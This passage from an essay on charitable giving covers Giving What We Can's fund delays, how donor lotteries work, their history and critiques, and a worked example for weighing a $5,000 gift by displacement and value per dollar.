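Giving What We Can's fund has been holding donations while its researchers look for new recipients. For years it divided donations between the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund, but both have closed, and Longview now suggests that its former donors try Giving What We Can's fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that its researchers approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. They aimed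 to finish that evaluation by December. If they approve the fund, it will probably get some of the gifts received since October, and the rest will wait for more evaluations in early 2027.

A few months' delay matters little to most donors, but delays can be longer than planned. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists a transfer of about $377,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2025. Some of that money came from earlier months and had been held while EA Funds merged with another charity. A donor who expects powerful AI soon should allow for such delays when estimating *s*, the share of donated money that is spent in time.

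Giving What We Can also lists a few funds it hasn't evaluated for donors who want their money distributed sooner. One is Founders Pledge's catastrophic risk fund. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports that the fund put more than $1 million into projects on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in those six months.

Before giving a larger sum to the ARM Fund, a donor should ask who legally holds the money. An April 2026 copy of its every.org page names Lightcone Infrastructure as the fund's host, but also says that every.org passes gifts to Effective Ventures Foundation USA.

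### How a donor lottery works

Carl Shulman set out the case for donor lotteries in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016). A $1,000 gift doesn't justify 1,000 hours of research, and some opportunities, such as funding a new staff position, need a minimum sum. A donor who could do more than 100 times as much good with $100,000 as with $1,000 should therefore prefer a 1% chance of directing $100,000 to the certainty of directing $1,000.

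Suppose twenty people each put $5,000 into a donor lottery, making a $100,000 pot. Each has a 5% chance of directing all of it, so on average each still directs $5,000. If a careful decision takes 40 hours, the twenty would spend 800 hours deciding separately. In the lottery only the winner does this work, so each person expects to spend two hours. At $60 an hour, 40 hours of work is worth $2,400, which is 48% of a $5,000 gift but only 2.4% of the pot.

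Joining the lottery doesn't, on average, move any money towards the other participants' favourite charities, so their taste matters less than it seems. Each participant has the same 5% chance of choosing where the pot goes.

Donor lotteries get good tax treatment if a charity holds the pot, usually in a donor-advised fund. Participants who can deduct the gift do so when they pay in, whether or not they win. Ordinary gambling would be taxed much less favorably because, as a reader of Shulman's post pointed out, the winnings would probably count as income, and US law limits how much of that income the winner can deduct as gifts.

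Shulman also described a version that deliberately uses displacement. A large donor plans to give $500,000 to a malaria charity, and a small donor gives that charity $1,000. In return, the large donor agrees to a 1% chance of giving $100,000 to a charity of the small donor's choice. The malaria charity loses nothing on average, because the small donor's $1,000 replaces an equal expected amount of the large donor's money.

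### The first lottery

Shulman organised the first lottery with Paul Christiano, who lent his donor-advised fund and published the terms in *Donor lottery details*. Eighteen people contributed $45,650 in total, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Christiano gave each donor a range of numbers in proportion to their contribution. In January 2017, a public random number from a US government agency determined the winner, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, whose $5,050 contribution had given him an 11% chance.

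The lottery was planned with a $100,000 prize, with Christiano covering any shortfall and keeping 1% for taking that risk. He instead reduced the prize to the amount donors had paid in, so he carried no risk and charged nothing. He also recommended that later lotteries use donation swaps, because his fund's $5,000 minimum had been a nuisance for small donors.

For his first grant, Telleen-Lawton decided to give $21,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism so that it could employ someone for a year, which his own $5,050 couldn't have paid for. But he had met the group by chance, nine months after the draw, when he taught at workshops it hosted near Prague. When he announced the grant, he still hadn't decided what to do with the other $24,650. Winners can be slow to decide where to give, which counts against the lottery for a donor with short timelines.

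### Objections to lotteries

In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), Jeff Kaufman accepted the theory behind donor lotteries but still thought they were slightly harmful on balance. He imagined a friend asking where he had donated that year. A donor who has lost a lottery has to explain why they seem to have gambled the money away, and can't advise the friend on where to donate. Kaufman also thought that someone able to find better charities than the experts should do the research anyway and publish it, since it might influence where other people give.

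His own experience is the strongest evidence against donor lotteries. When he earned enough to give as much as a lottery winner, he didn't spend much more time deciding where to give, and he thinks he chose the same places he would have with less money. If most winners are like him, a lottery allocates the money no better than twenty separate gifts would have.

*Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2025) doubted that everyone who enters a lottery is equally good at evaluating grants. The author preferred EA Funds, which chooses its evaluators for their ability and keeps them, while each lottery has a new winner. But a winner who doubts their own judgement can give the whole pot to a fund, so participants only need to trust themselves to know when to do that. EA Funds also had less continuity than the author expected, since it replaced its whole AI team the following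 year.

A lottery is a poor choice for a donor who already knows of one excellent small opportunity. Suppose a project can use $20,000 at 10 units of good per dollar, and everything else the donor knows of produces 6. Giving the project $5,000 directly produces 50,000 units. Putting that $5,000 into a $100,000 lottery gives the donor a 5% chance to fill the project's whole gap and give the other $80,000 elsewhere. Winning would produce 680,000 units, so the lottery entry is worth 34,000 units in expectation.

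### Whether one is running now

Giving What We Can no longer runs donor lotteries. It had held 16 since 2018, with total winnings of $4.7 million, and drew the last in January 2025, according to its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025). It stopped in order to concentrate on its giving pledge, and was in early talks about handing the lottery to EA Funds or the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither seems to have started one by late 2026.

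Friends can still organise their own donor lottery. Twenty people could each promise $5,000 to whichever charity the winner picks, then pay the charity directly, so nobody needs a special account. This works only if the nineteen losers keep their word.

### A donor with $5,000 and ten hours

Suppose a donor is choosing between a well-funded research group, a pooled fund, a candidate for Congress and a colleague's small project. The donor is single, earns $150,000, doesn't itemize and has made no other gifts this year. A deductible gift saves them $240 in tax, so giving $5,240 to the group or the fund costs them the same as giving $5,000 to the candidate or the colleague's project.

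As in the earlier invented example, a freed dollar does 4.8 units of good. The donor makes these guesses about the rest:

| Gift | *f* | *v* | Value per dollar | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 0.6 | 8 | 6.08 | 31,900 |
| Pooled fund | 0.2 | 7 | 6.56 | 34,400 |
| Candidate | 0 | 6 | 6 | 30,000 |
| Colleague's project | 0.3 | 9 | 7.74 | 38,700 |

For the candidate, the donor assumes that each extra victory costs roughly $5 million, so $5,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the winner. They value a victory at 30 million units. For the colleague, the *f* of 0.3 reflects the chance that one of the new quick-grant programmes would have paid.

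The colleague's project ranks first on the donor's estimate of its quality, but the fund is better if *v* is below about 7.8. An overestimate of 16% would reverse the order, and people easily overrate their colleagues by more than that.

Displacement can also change the order, since the research group would come first if its *f* were below 0.19. But as *f* goes from 0 to 1, the group's total only varies between about 25,200 and 41,900. The colleague's total would range from 17,700 to 59,700 if *v* could be anything from 3 to 15, which is quite possible for a new project. The candidate's total is just as uncertain, since it doubles if the gift has a 1 in 500 chance of changing the result. In this example, then, the ranking depends more on *v* than on *f*.

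Of the donor's ten hours, one is enough to send the research group the four questions and read the answers, and another is enough to read about the fund. Most congressional primaries are more than a year away, so the political gift can wait until there is a particular candidate to consider. That leaves eight hours for the colleague's project. The donor could read the plan closely, ask which funders have refused it, and call two people who know the subject but not the colleague.

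Suppose the project's *v* is equally likely to be 3, 9 or 15. Without checking, the donor gives to the colleague and does 38,700 units of good on average. If the donor spends the eight hours checking and learns the true value, they give to the fund instead when *v* is 3, which raises the average to about 44,300. That gain is about what giving the fund another $850 would achieve, so each hour of checking is worth about $106. If the check caught a bad project only half the time, each hour would be worth about $53.
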